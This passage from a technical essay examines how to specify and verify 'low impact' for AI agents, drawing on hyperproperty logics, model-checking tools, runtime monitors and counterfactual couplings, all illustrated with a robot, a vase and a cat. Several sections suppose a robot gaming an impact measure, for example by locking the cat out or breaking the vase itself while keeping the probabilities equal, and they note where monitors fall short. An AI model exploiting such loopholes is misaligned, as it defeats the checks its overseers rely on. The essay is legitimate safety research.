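Both logics are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. Stuttering HyperLTL is undecidable even for formulas with only one kind of quantifier, if they mix ordinary comparison with comparison that skips steps. Formulas that use a single skipping rule for all comparisons between runs are decidable, with the same complexity as HyperLTL. The bounded-distance fragment is also decidable, but exponentially harder. A requirement that outside events match step by step, while the protected variables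 need only change in the same order, mixes the two kinds of comparison and so falls outside the fragment that Bozzelli and colleagues prove decidable.

### Checking all pairs by self-composition

Existing algorithms can check the all-pairs formula, because self-composition turns the check into an ordinary LTL problem about a larger model. According to the appendix of *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Barthe and colleagues used the technique for noninterference, and others extended it to wider classes of security policies. For two runs, self-composition works as follows.

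1. Form all pairs (s, s′) of states of the world model.
2. Let (s, s′) lead to (t, t′) whenever *s* can lead to *t* and s′ can lead to t′. A run through the pairs is then two runs of the original model side by side. *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (2019) describes this as zipping sequences, so that [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] become [(1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6)].
3. Drop the quantifiers and read the rest as an LTL formula about one run through the pairs, in which vase_π refers to the first half of each pair and vase_π′ to the second.
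4. Translate the negation of this formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating runs, and search the paired model for a run that it accepts.

If there is no such run, the requirement holds. If the search finds one, unzipping it gives an action run and a baseline run that together show the violation.

Suppose the robot can be at the start, midway or across, and the vase can be whole or broken. That gives 6 states and 36 pairs of states. The robot never leaves the start in the baseline half, so at most 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 pairs can occur. If both halves share the cat's jumps and the robot takes the long route, the vase is always in the same condition in both. That leaves at most 6 pairs, and none of them is a violation. On the short route, one step is enough to reach a pair where the robot is midway and its vase is broken while the baseline vase is whole.

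A model with *n* states has *n*² pairs of states. With 30 binary variables, there can be 2³⁰ states and 2⁶⁰ pairs, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. At one byte per pair, a full list would fill more than a million terabytes. But describing a pair takes only 60 variables, and a program that manipulates formulas over those variables doesn't have to list any states.

*Algorithms for Model Checking HyperLTL and HyperCTL∗* (Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez, 2015) uses this to build the tool MCHyper. The tool takes as input a digital circuit, whose latches are its binary variables. If the formula has *k* quantifiers, all universal or all existential, MCHyper builds a new circuit with at most *kn* + *m* latches, where *n* is the number of latches in the original circuit and *m* is the length of the formula. An off-the-shelf hardware checker then searches the new circuit. The method also covers formulas such as the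 stepwise one, in which both quantifiers are universal but the second is inside a G.

### Finding a match for every run

Self-composition doesn't settle the some-match formula, because an action run that disagrees with one baseline run may still agree with another. *AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) checks such formulas by testing whether one set of runs contains another. For low impact, the procedure first builds an automaton that reads an action run and guesses a baseline run alongside it, step by step. The automaton accepts the action run if some guess agrees with it throughout. The requirement holds if the automaton accepts every action run of the model.

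The hard part is showing that no guess succeeds. The checker has to track the set of states that a still-matching baseline run could be in, and a model with *n* states has 2ⁿ such sets. The six-state room has 64, but for a model with 30 binary variables the number of sets has more than 300 million digits. Language-inclusion programs, which do this comparison, try to reach an answer after exploring only a few of them.

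An alternative is to choose the baseline run step by step, which Finkbeiner describes as a game. One player extends the action run by a step, and the other replies with a step of the baseline run that must keep the two runs in agreement. A winning strategy for the second player proves the some-match formula. If the outside events fully determine what happens under the baseline, an obvious strategy is to copy those events, and checking that it works is again an all-pairs problem.

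The game can fail even when a match exists, because the second player doesn't know the future. Suppose the cat spends each day either upstairs or downstairs and can break the vase only from downstairs. The second player must choose the cat's location in the baseline run in the morning, before seeing whether the vase breaks in the action run that evening. If the protected variables don't show where the cat is, either choice may turn out wrong. Such cases seem to be rare. On randomly generated problems, Beutner and Finkbeiner found that the property held in 61.1% of cases and that the game proved it in 60.4%.

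### What each alternation costs

A switch between ∀ and ∃ is a quantifier alternation. The all-pairs and stepwise formulas have none, and the some-match formula has one. A formula with two might assert that there is some speed setting for the robot under which every action run has a matching baseline run. The memory that model checking needs in the worst case depends mainly on this number:

| Alternations | Memory, by number of states in the model | Memory, by length of the formula |
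|---|---|---|
| 0 | logarithmic | polynomial |
| 1 | polynomial | exponential |
| 2 | exponential | doubly exponential |

Each further alternation adds another exponential to both columns. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) notes that without alternation the complexity is exactly that of ordinary LTL, so comparing two runs is no harder by this measure than examining one. For formulas with any number of alternations, *TAPAAL HyperLTL* (2025) gives the class as TOWER-complete, named for the growing tower of exponents.

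The 30-variable model illustrates the first two rows. To follow one pair of runs, a checker stores only the current pair of states, which takes 60 bits. To follow one action run together with all the baseline states that still match, it needs one bit for each state, or 2³⁰ bits, which is 128 megabytes. Both figures leave out the formula's automaton and the bookkeeping of a practical search, and neither measures running time.

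According to Finkbeiner's survey, a formula with one quantifier alternation is also much easier to check if the model is acyclic, meaning that it never returns to an earlier state except by staying in a final one. Checking is then in NP or coNP, depending on which quantifier comes first, instead of PSPACE-complete. A world model that includes a clock and stops at a deadline is acyclic, so a designer who needs a some-match guarantee only for the next hundred steps has an easier problem in theory, although adding the clock can multiply the number of states by a hundred.

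In practice, extra alternations may slow checking less than the table suggests. Beutner and Finkbeiner tested random formulas with one to four alternations and found that the automaton operation for each further alternation took hardly longer than the previous one.

### What the tools manage

The largest designs in the literature were checked against formulas without quantifier alternation. Finkbeiner and colleagues ran MCHyper on an Ethernet controller with 21,093 latches, and it found a forbidden flow of information in 6.27 seconds. Proving that a property holds is harder than finding a violation. On a controller for a common hardware bus, with 254 latches, the tool proved in 1.38 seconds that no information reaches the bus while writing is disabled. In 1.25 seconds, it also proved that the code words produced by an encoder for a standard error-correcting code differ in at least three bits,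 using the same counting formula as a deviation budget.

A limit on the number of different outcomes was harder to check. For the bus controller, the tool confirmed a leak of 3 bits but timed out before proving an upper limit of about 3.17 bits, or nine outcomes. By Yasuoka and Terauchi's formula, refuting such a limit takes ten runs.

The wording of a formula can also decide whether a proof succeeds. When they checked whether a protocol treats competing processes alike, Finkbeiner and colleagues began with a formula of the same shape as the all-pairs one: if the inputs always correspond, the results always correspond. No finite observation refutes such a formula, since the inputs might stop corresponding later. They replaced it with "the results correspond until the inputs first fail to", which means the same provided that any input is possible at any time. This cut the checking times and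 let them verify the protocol for seven processes. For low impact, the equivalent is

∀π. ∀π′. (act_π ∧ base_π′) → ((p_π = p_π′) W (out_π ≠ out_π′)),

which is 2-safety.

AutoHyper was the first complete tool for formulas with alternations, meaning that with enough time and memory it can settle any HyperLTL formula on any finite model. The models it was tested on were small. Beutner and Finkbeiner report that it took 96.1 seconds on a concurrent data structure with 4,941 states, while HyperQube, the main rival at the time, took 618 seconds. HyperQube does bounded model checking, so it follows runs only to a fixed depth. It therefore cannot prove a some-match formula of the kind shown here, which requires agreement at every step forever, unless every run ends by a known time. HyperQube also gave the wrong answer on 2 of the 13 problems in that comparison, so a guarantee also depends on the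 checker being correct.

The most recent comparison is in *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, November 2026), which tests the tool OmegaHyper, a reworked AutoHyper, against five others on 120 problems. Nearly all the problems have at most one alternation. The tests ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. OmegaHyper settled 113 of the problems, and on one robot-planning problem with a 60 × 60 grid it took 1.1 seconds, compared with 318 for AutoHyper.

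OmegaHyper achieves part of the gain by keeping variables out of the list of states if they never change during a run or if they take a fresh value at every step. In one three-bit security example, this reduced 9,342 states to 731. World models for low impact should benefit, since outside events such as the cat's jumps are often variables that take a fresh value at every step.

The comparison also shows that tools can find violations in much larger models than those in which they can prove there are none. HyperLasso, a bounded tool from 2026, refuted a property in 1.2 seconds on a combined model with about 10³⁰ states, but no tool could prove a related property that does hold at the same size. The largest models for which OmegaHyper proved a property with ∀ followed by ∃ had about 10¹⁴ combined states, and the three true properties that no tool could prove involved between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰.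 A 30-variable world model, with up to 10¹⁸ pairs of states, falls between these sizes, so whether a some-match proof would succeed probably depends on how many of the variables are of the easy kinds. An all-pairs proof looks feasible, since 30 variables is far fewer than the bus controller's 254 latches, though circuits have a regular structure that a model of a household may lack.

Someone also has to write the model, and most of these tools read low-level descriptions close to circuits. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) lets users describe a system much more abstractly. *TAPAAL HyperLTL* accepts Petri nets, a graphical notation for distributed systems, and its case study is congestion and delay in computer networks. An AI that manages network traffic would be a more realistic early candidate for these methods than a household robot, because engineers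 already have models of the network.

### Watching the AI while it runs

If the model is too large to check in advance, an operator can monitor the AI as it runs. Finkbeiner's survey distinguishes two settings for monitoring hyperproperties. In the parallel setting, the monitor reads a fixed number of runs together, one step at a time. In the sequential setting, it reads complete runs one after another, comparing each new run with the earlier ones it has stored.

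Neither setting fits low impact directly, because the world produces only the action run. An operator could record some days with the robot switched off and use the sequential method. But 100 days of each kind give 10,000 pairs, and hardly any of those pairs would have the same outside events on both days. The all-pairs formula constrains only pairs whose outside events match, so the monitor would have almost nothing to check.

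The monitor therefore has to simulate the baseline run itself. This puts the problem in the parallel setting with two runs, one real and one simulated. At each step the monitor reads the actual state and the outside events, then advances the simulated world with the same events and an idle AI. It passes both states to an automaton built from the formula and raises an alarm if the automaton reaches a violation. It stores only the simulated state and the state of the automaton, so each step takes little memory and computation even when the full model is far too large to check.

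The monitor's alarms are only as reliable as its simulation. If residents react to the robot, copying their observed movements into the simulated world gives the wrong baseline. Errors also build up when the baseline is inaction from the beginning, because after a month the monitor is comparing the real house with one it has simulated for a month. The stepwise baseline restarts the simulation from the observed state at every step, so errors have less time to grow, but the monitor then can't detect many small changes adding up. The monitor also compares states that have already occurred, so it raises an alarm about the vase only after the vase has broken, unless it also simulates the AI's next action before allowing it.

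## If the world is random, which baseline run should an action run be compared with?

If a monitor copies the observed cat into its simulated room, the cat jumps in both runs or in neither. This is only one way to pair the runs. Naiff and Goel note that in a random world the baseline state at time *t* is in general a random variable. There is no single baseline run until someone specifies which baseline runs go with which action runs, and how often.

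Mathematicians call such a rule a coupling. *Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains* (2022) defines a coupling of two distributions μ and ν as a pair of random variables X and Y with a joint distribution, under which X alone follows μ and Y alone follows ν. Here X is the action run and Y is the baseline run. A coupling keeps the probabilities within each world the same and adds only how likely each action run is to occur together with each baseline run.

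### Three comparisons

On the short route, the vase survives only if the cat spares it (0.90) and the robot misses it (0.95). It therefore breaks with probability 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145, against 0.10 under the baseline. Let *x* be the probability that it breaks in both runs of a pair. It then breaks in the action run alone with probability 0.145 − x and in the baseline run alone with probability 0.10 − x, so the two runs disagree about the vase with probability

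0.245 − 2x.

Depending on the coupling, *x* can be anything from 0 to 0.10, which puts the disagreement anywhere between 0.045 and 0.245.

One way to avoid this choice is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of pairs of runs. By that measure, the short route has an impact of 0.045 and the long route has none.

A designer could instead draw the two runs independently, like comparing one day with the robot to a different day without it. Then x = 0.145 × 0.10 = 0.0145, and the runs disagree with probability 0.216. Most of that disagreement would occur even without the robot. Two independent baseline runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, because the cat may break the vase in one run but not the other.

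The two runs can instead share their chance events, so that the cat does the same things in both. On the short route, if the cat breaks the vase in one run, it also does so in the other, so x = 0.10. The outcomes differ only when the cat doesn't break the vase and the robot does, which has probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. They never differ on the long route or between two baseline runs.

So far, comparing probabilities and sharing the noise have given the same figures. Now suppose the room has two shelves. The cat visits each with probability 0.10, never both, and breaks a vase if it finds one. The robot moves the vase from the left shelf to the right. The vase breaks with probability 0.10 whether or not the robot moves it, so comparing probabilities shows no difference. But when the two runs share the noise, a visit to the left shelf breaks the vase only in the baseline run, and a visit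 to the right shelf breaks it only in the action run, so the robot's move changes whether the vase breaks in 20% of pairs.

| Compared with the baseline | Difference in probability | Disagreement, independent runs | Disagreement, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline itself | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Long route | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.045 | 0.216 | 0.045 |
| Moving the vase | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

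### The most lenient comparison

The standard measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance, the largest gap in probability that any event shows:

TV(μ, ν) = sup over events A of | μ(A) − ν(A) |.

For the condition of the vase on the short route, this is 0.045. (Conventions differ. The norm in *An introduction to Coupling* (2025) is twice as large, so a limit of 0.05 under one convention is 0.10 under the other.)

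The coupling inequality connects this distance to pairs of runs. For every coupling,

TV(μ, ν) ≤ P(X ≠ Y).

The bound holds because, for any event A, such as "the vase breaks", X can fall in A more often than Y only through pairs in which X is in A and Y is not. X and Y differ in all of those pairs. *The random geometry of equilibrium phases* states that any two random variables have an optimal coupling, for which the two sides of the bound are equal. With finitely many outcomes, one can build this coupling by pairing each outcome with itself as often as both distributions allow, then matching up whatever is left over.

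A limit of ε on total variation distance therefore means that *some* coupling keeps the disagreement within ε. Limiting the disagreement to ε under a particular coupling, whether independent or shared, always limits the total variation distance to ε as well. The converse is false, and moving the vase is a counterexample. For the same ε, comparing distributions is thus the most lenient of the three readings.

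This resembles the some-match version for sets of runs, which also lets the designer pick the most favourable baseline run, but a coupling has to use each baseline run in proportion to its probability. The some-match version accepted the short route because a baseline run with a broken vase exists. Total variation distance rejects it for any ε below 0.045, because baseline runs with a broken vase are too improbable to match all the short-route runs with one.

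If the deviation is a number instead of a yes or no, the corresponding quantity is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average deviation that any coupling allows.

The distance also depends on which variables the distributions describe, and over what period. The robot's own position differs between the baseline and almost any action run, so the distance between distributions of complete states would be close to 1. A designer therefore has to compare only the protected variables. Comparing those one moment at a time can miss a change in their pattern over time. For example, a resident might toss a coin every evening to decide whether to light a lamp, and the robot might replace this with a single toss whose result it repeats forever. The lamp is lit with probability ½ on each evening in both worlds, but the distance between the distributions of the first ten evenings is about 0.998,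 because the baseline hardly ever produces ten identical evenings.

For whole runs, *On maximal agreement couplings* (2016) proves that a single coupling can minimize the probability that two runs have disagreed by time *t*, for every *t* at once. That minimum equals the total variation distance between the distributions of their first *t* steps. The same coupling is therefore the most lenient for both a one-day limit and a one-year limit.

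Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is in the same family but even more lenient. It takes the largest change in the probability of any single description of the world, whereas total variation distance adds up changes across many descriptions. Suppose a description consists of 1,000 yes-or-no facts, all fair coin tosses at baseline, and the AI fixes the first fact at "yes". The total variation distance is 0.5, but the probability of any one description changes by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A limit on Armstrong and Levinstein's measure would therefore let the AI fix that fact, even if the fact were whether the power grid works. They remark that softer versions of their maximum could also work, and with millions of variables one of these looks necessary.

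### What the MDP leaves out

Sharing the noise seemed natural because we pictured the same cat on the same day in both runs. But an MDP gives the probabilities of the next state for each action separately, and the AI takes only one action at a time, so the MDP doesn't specify how the outcomes of two actions are related. If the state records only the vase's condition, the long route and the move between shelves have the same MDP, with probability 0.10 of a broken vase whatever the robot does. The shared-noise disagreement is 0 for the long route and 0.20 for the move, so it can't be calculated from that MDP alone.

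A more detailed state helps with chance events that have already happened. If the cat settles on a shelf before the robot acts, and the state records which shelf, both runs start with the cat in the same place. Later chance events can still turn out differently in the two runs.

Medical statisticians face the same problem. *What's the Harm?* (2022) gives each patient two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. A patient is harmed if the outcome is bad with the treatment and would have been good without it. No one can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so the data only partly determine the joint distribution. According to *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), the fraction harmed remains undetermined even if treatment is assigned as good as randomly among similar patients, and the bounds that follow from the probabilities alone are often too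 wide to be useful. In a trial of the robot, if 145 of 1,000 households with a robot lost a vase and 100 of 1,000 without one did, the robot may have broken the vase in as few as 4.5% of households or as many as 14.5%.

What settles the matter is a structural causal model (SCM), which separates chance from mechanism:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ).

Aₜ is the action, Uₜ is all the randomness in that step, and *f* is a fixed function. Once Uₜ has a value, nothing random remains, so one can evaluate *f* twice with the same Uₜ, once with the AI's action and once with the baseline action.

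Many SCMs fit the same MDP. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states, which have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under another. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1. Under each action, each state occupies a stretch of that interval as long as its probability, and the next state is the one whose stretch contains U. Suppose the first action led to state 2. If the states lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the other action would have led to state 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to state 4. Both orders reproduce the MDP exactly, so no amount of data from the system could distinguish them.

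### Choosing a causal model

Oberst and Sontag narrow the choice with a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, an outcome *i* can change to another outcome *j* under a different action only if that action multiplies the probability of *j* by a larger factor than the probability of *i*. This rules out the first ordering above, since the second action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged.

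Their Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition. It gives each possible next state *j* a random score gⱼ from a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. The next state is the one with the highest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of reaching *j* under the action taken. To estimate what would have happened under another action, we draw many sets of scores, keep those that would have produced the observed state, replace the probabilities with those of the other action, and see which state now has the highest value.

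With only two outcomes, stability always selects the coupling with the least disagreement. For the vase's condition, this coupling correctly gives 0 on the long route and 0.045 on the short one. It also gives 0 for the move between shelves, but the true figure is 0.20.

Recording more in the state can cause the opposite error. Suppose the state includes the robot's position and we treat the crossing as one step. Afterwards the robot is across the room in the action run and at its starting point in the baseline run, so no next state is possible in both. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that the observation then has no effect on a Gumbel-max model's counterfactual probabilities. The runs are in effect independent, and the harmless long route scores 0.18 again. The paper therefore considers only counterfactual runs on which the observation regains some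 influence within *k* steps. That restriction suits someone searching for a better policy, but a low-impact requirement has its baseline fixed in advance and must cover whatever runs that baseline produces.

A better repair for low impact is to give each part of the world its own equation and its own noise. The cat has one equation, the robot's arm has another, and a third computes the vase's condition from the other two. The cat's noise is then the same in both runs whatever the robot does, and moving the vase scores 0.20.

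This also closes the loophole that matching outside events left for a robot that frightens the cat into jumping. In an SCM, the cat's equation can take the robot's position as an input. The two runs then share the cat's mood and sleepiness, but the cat can jump in one run and not in the other.

Someone still has to write the equations, and data can't fully test them. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) avoid committing to one model by computing the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities over all SCMs that fit the MDP. Doing this directly is infeasible because each value of U specifies a next state for every combination of state and action. A room with six states and three actions already has 6¹⁸, or about 10¹⁴, such values. Lally et al. prove that for MDPs the calculation reduces to short formulas.

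Without further assumptions, the bounds on a counterfactual probability are often 0 and 1. In an example from Lally and colleagues, two next states have ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but given the observed run, the counterfactual probability of each could be anything from 0 to 1. Gumbel-max gives 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this odd because the second state was possible in the observed run and did not occur, which is hardly a reason to think it more likely. They add a rule, counterfactual monotonicity, under which an observed outcome can't become less likely in the counterfactual world, and a possible outcome that did not occur can't become more likely. With this rule and stability, the bounds narrow to exactly 0.4 for the first state and 0.6 for the second.

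Monotonicity is plausible for a patient's response to a drug, but the two shelves violate it. If the vase broke on the right shelf, it would certainly have survived on the left, so the probability of a broken vase drops from 0.10 to 0. When the state records only the vase's condition, bounds computed under monotonicity exclude the true probability. A verifier who needs a guarantee should use the wide bounds or defend the extra assumptions as part of the world model. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to MDPs whose probabilities are known only within intervals.

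Any of these models can also be wrong about the world. Oberst and Sontag tested theirs on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, after hiding from it the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under a newly learned treatment policy. That policy was in fact worse than the doctors' own. In the case they examined closely, it would have stopped treatment while the patient's hidden glucose level was dangerously low.

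### Counterfactuals in temporal logic

Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, built such comparisons into a specification language called PCFTL. Its main operator, written I@t. P≥p(φ), applies to a run observed so far. It holds if φ would have had probability at least *p*, had the change I been in force from *t* steps ago. The change is usually a switch of policy. For low impact, one could require that whenever the vase has just broken,

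noop@t. P≥0.9(F broken),

meaning that if the AI had done nothing for the last *t* steps, the vase would have broken anyway with probability at least 0.9. Here F covers only those *t* steps. With t = 0 there is no observed stretch to share, and the operator gives ordinary probabilities. PCFTL also has an operator for the difference between two policies, which at t = 0 expresses the comparison of distributions.

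The formulas can cover what happens after the observed run ends, so they can include delayed effects. In Kazemi and Paoletti's example, neither the actual robot nor its counterfactual version has hit an obstacle so far, but they are now in different places and face different risks. Kazemi and Paoletti check a formula by sampling from a Gumbel-max model, so the result has some statistical error and depends on that model's assumptions.

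Counterfactual logics without probabilities need another way to pick the baseline run. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, start from the philosopher David Lewis's theory, in which a claim about what would have happened depends on the most similar worlds where the supposition is true. The baseline runs are then the idle runs most similar to the action run. If similarity means having the same chance events, this amounts to sharing the noise. If it means having the same outcomes, the result is the some-match version, with the same leniency. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) lets counterfactual and temporal operators nest freely. A stepwise baseline needs this nesting because it is defined at every moment by what would have followed from inaction. However, the complexity is then a tower of exponentials that grows with the number of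 nested counterfactuals.

Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, offer a middle course. Their logic can condition on everything that the environment does, even over an infinite run. Put the action room and the baseline room side by side and let one cat drive both. A designer can then require that, for all but a fraction δ of the cat's possible runs,

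| P(F broken | cat) − P(F broken′ | cat) | ≤ ε,

where broken′ refers to the baseline room. Only the cat is shared, and probabilities take care of everything else, including slips of the robot's arm. On the short route the difference is 0.05 whenever the cat spares the vase. For the move between shelves it is 1 on 20% of the cat's runs. No SCM is necessary, provided that the AI has no influence on the cat.

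Carelli and Finkbeiner condition in this way because a system's overall probability of failure doesn't show whether its failures are spread evenly or concentrated in some environments. A system with an overall failure probability of only 0.05 may fail more than 40% of the time in a tenth of the environments it meets.

### Which comparison makes a good requirement?

Independent pairs are the easiest to collect, since they need only one record of a day with the AI and another of a day without it. But they make a seriously flawed requirement. Suppose the robot locks the cat out, so that the vase never breaks. Its run then disagrees with an independent baseline run with probability 0.10, while two independent baseline runs disagree with probability 0.18. Under a limit of 0.15, doing nothing fails and locking the cat out passes. A designer could correct for this by doubling the disagreement between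 the two worlds and subtracting the disagreement between independent runs within each world. For the short route, that gives 2 × 0.216 − 0.18 − 0.248 ≈ 0.004. But the corrected figure is 0 whenever the two worlds' probabilities match, so it is again a comparison of distributions.

Comparing distributions has the advantage that the MDP is enough. Trials can estimate the probabilities, and no untestable causal model enters. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, point out that once the policy is fixed, a verifier can evaluate each probability separately on the original model, without self-composition. (This applies to the probabilities of chosen events. Total variation distance between whole runs is much harder to compute.)

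The strongest argument for comparing distributions rather than single runs is that the world is chaotic. With shared noise, the two runs in Armstrong and Levinstein's election example may end with different governments because of one breakfast, even though the probability of each result hardly changes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) recommends comparing probabilities for this reason and reports that nobody had yet built such a penalty. For testing agents, but not for training them, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) had already compared many sampled states that could follow inaction with many that could follow the agent's actions, because its environments are chaotic.

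Requiring only equal probabilities also lets a robot trade one harm for another. It could lock the cat out and then smash the vase itself one day in ten. The vase still breaks with probability 0.10, so the distributions match, but if the robot picks its days independently, then on 18% of days the outcome differs from what the cat would have caused. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* considers a similar case, in which a person knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere on those occasions and should not break the vase on the others. Only a comparison with one specific counterfactual can ensure both. The paper suggests using the same random seed for both runs, but leaves open how to do this outside a simulation. Even in a simulation, a shared seed may not be enough. If the robot's movement uses up one extra random number, every later event gets a different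 number, and the cat may behave differently in the two runs.

Shared noise has other merits. It can assign responsibility for a single run, in the way that a malpractice case asks whether the patient would have been injured but for the doctor's mistake. And it gives inaction a clean record, a property also found in the measure of harm in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), where an agent that always takes the default action has an expected harm of zero. (It also needs fewer simulated runs to detect a small difference.)

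Measures of harm, however, count only changes for the worse, while low impact counts changes in both directions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for instance, uses the probability that a decision turns out badly in cases where the baseline decision turned out well. For the move between shelves, that probability is 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. It excludes the 10% of days on which the robot saves the vase.

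The choice of coupling matters less for rare disasters. Two runs can differ on whether an event happens only if it happens in at least one of them, so the probability that they differ is at most the sum of the event's probabilities in the two runs. If a house fire has probability 0.0001 with the robot and 0.0001 without it, then under any coupling at most 0.02% of pairs have a fire in one run but not the other. This bound follows from the MDP alone, so it holds under every causal model.

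For common events, a designer will probably have to choose for each variable whether to share the noise between the two runs or compare distributions. People understand the mechanisms behind vases, doors and bank balances well enough to write them down, so sharing the noise is feasible, and it catches swaps of outcomes that leave the probabilities unchanged. Comparing distributions makes more sense for elections and next month's weather, but it allows the AI to rearrange individual outcomes of those variables as long as it keeps the odds the same.

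## Which probabilistic logics can express it?

For a program to check any of these comparisons, a designer has to write it in a logic with probabilities. The standard one, PCTL, combines temporal operators such as F and G with an operator P for the probability that a run from a given state satisfies a temporal formula. For example, P≤0.15(F broken) limits the chance of a broken vase to 0.15. PCTL can compare a probability only with a fixed number, not with the probability of something in another run.

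A designer who knows that the cat breaks the vase with probability 0.10 can work out the limit of 0.15 by hand, but must recalculate it whenever the household changes. Three newer logics include the comparison in the formula. Most of their published examples concern security, and the low-impact formulas below adapt them.

### Comparing starting states

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, gave names to starting states, so that one formula can mention the probabilities from several of them. Their logic applies to Markov chains, which are MDPs with every choice already settled. For low impact, put the room under the AI's policy and the room under the baseline into one chain, and let the labels act and base mark the two starting states. A limit on how much the AI raises the chance of a broken vase is then

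∀s. ∀s′. (act_s ∧ base_s′) → P(F broken_s) − P(F broken_s′) ≤ ε.

Here *s* and *s*′ range over states, act_s means that *s* has the label act, and P(F broken_s) is the probability that the vase breaks at some point in a run from *s*. On the short route the difference is 0.145 − 0.10 = 0.045, so the robot passes if ε is 0.05. A second inequality, with *s* and *s*′ exchanged on the right, also limits any fall in the probability. (Gerlach and colleagues reduce comparisons of this simple kind to a few calculations of expected reward.)

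A Markov chain has no room for people whose behaviour the model leaves open. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended HyperPCTL to MDPs by adding quantifiers over schedulers, although no algorithm can decide every formula of the extended logic. Suppose the model has the AI's policy built in and leaves the residents' choices open. The formula now starts with

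∀σ. ∀s(σ). ∀s′(σ).

and continues as before. The notation s(σ) means that the scheduler σ settles the open choices in runs from *s*.

A single scheduler can still make the residents behave differently in the two worlds, because the action world and the baseline world consist of different states. If a resident is free to shut the cat out in the morning, some scheduler has the resident do so only in the baseline world. The vase is then safe there, and even the long route fails, with a 0.10 probability of breaking the vase in the action world against 0 in the baseline world.

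HyperPCTL can repair this, because its state variables range over all states and not only the initial ones:

∀σ. ∀s(σ). ∀s′(σ). ∃t(σ). ∃t′(σ). (act_s ∧ base_s′ ∧ (twin_t,t′ → P(X shut_t) = P(X shut_t′))) → P(F broken_s) − P(F broken_s′) ≤ ε.

Two states are twins if they are alike in everything except which world they belong to, and *shut* means that the resident has just shut the cat out. The limit now has to hold unless the scheduler treats some pair of twins differently. The condition on twins covers all pairs, but its quantifiers turn into ∃ because it is to the left of the arrow. The robot's position is part of the state, so a resident can still go round by the garden when the robot blocks the doorway. The formula rules out only a resident who behaves differently in identical circumstances. This settles the question of people's reactions that noninterference left open, but it requires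 following four copies of the model instead of two. It works only for schedulers without memory, which choose based on the current state alone.

### The same limit at every time step

Write F⁼ᵗ φ for "φ holds exactly *t* steps from now", which HyperPCTL expresses as an "until" with the time interval [t, t]. To limit the difference throughout a period of T steps, a designer can join T copies of the condition with "and":

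| P(F⁼ᵗ broken_s) − P(F⁼ᵗ broken_s′) | ≤ ε for t = 1, …, T.

The limit on the absolute value stands for two inequalities at each step, so a period of 100 steps requires 200. That is manageable, but a limit with no end date would require infinitely many.

There is a tempting shortcut. HyperPCTL allows one P inside another, and Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour use this for probabilistic noninterference, requiring that at every moment the next public event be equally likely in both runs. With a tolerance added, their formula becomes

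P( G( | P(X broken_s) − P(X broken_s′) | ≤ ε ) ) = 1.

This requirement is far too strict. The cat may already have broken the vase in one run but not in the other. From then on, the chance that the vase is broken at the next step is 1 in the first run and at most 0.10 in the second, so the baseline fails the requirement when compared with itself, for any ε below 0.9.

This is because HyperPCTL gives the two runs independent chance events. Its semantics uses self-composition and defines the probability of moving from (s, s′) to (t, t′) as the product p(t | s) · p(t′ | s′). The independence doesn't matter when each P involves only one run, as in the T conditions above, because a coupling doesn't change the probabilities within each world. When a P involves both runs, the formula has the faults of independent pairs. For example, P(F⁼ᵀ(broken_s ≠ broken_s′)) is 0.18 even when the baseline is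 compared with itself.

The stepwise baseline fits HyperPCTL well. Give the model two versions of every state. In the version labelled go, the AI takes the next action of its policy and is idle from then on, and in the version labelled idle it is idle throughout. The requirement is

∀s. ∀s′. (go_s ∧ idle_s′ ∧ twin_s,s′) → | P(F broken_s) − P(F broken_s′) | ≤ ε,

where twins now differ only in that label. Since F looks arbitrarily far ahead, the formula also covers delayed effects. The designer should first delete any states that the AI can never reach under its policy, because the quantifiers would include them.

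### Comparing schedulers

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced Probabilistic Hyper Logic (PHL), whose formulas can refer to both schedulers and the runs they produce. P(F broken_σ) is the probability that the vase breaks when scheduler σ makes the choices, and ∀π:σ means "for every run π that σ can produce". A formula can use a condition on runs to select schedulers, and then compare the probabilities they give. PHL is also undecidable in general.

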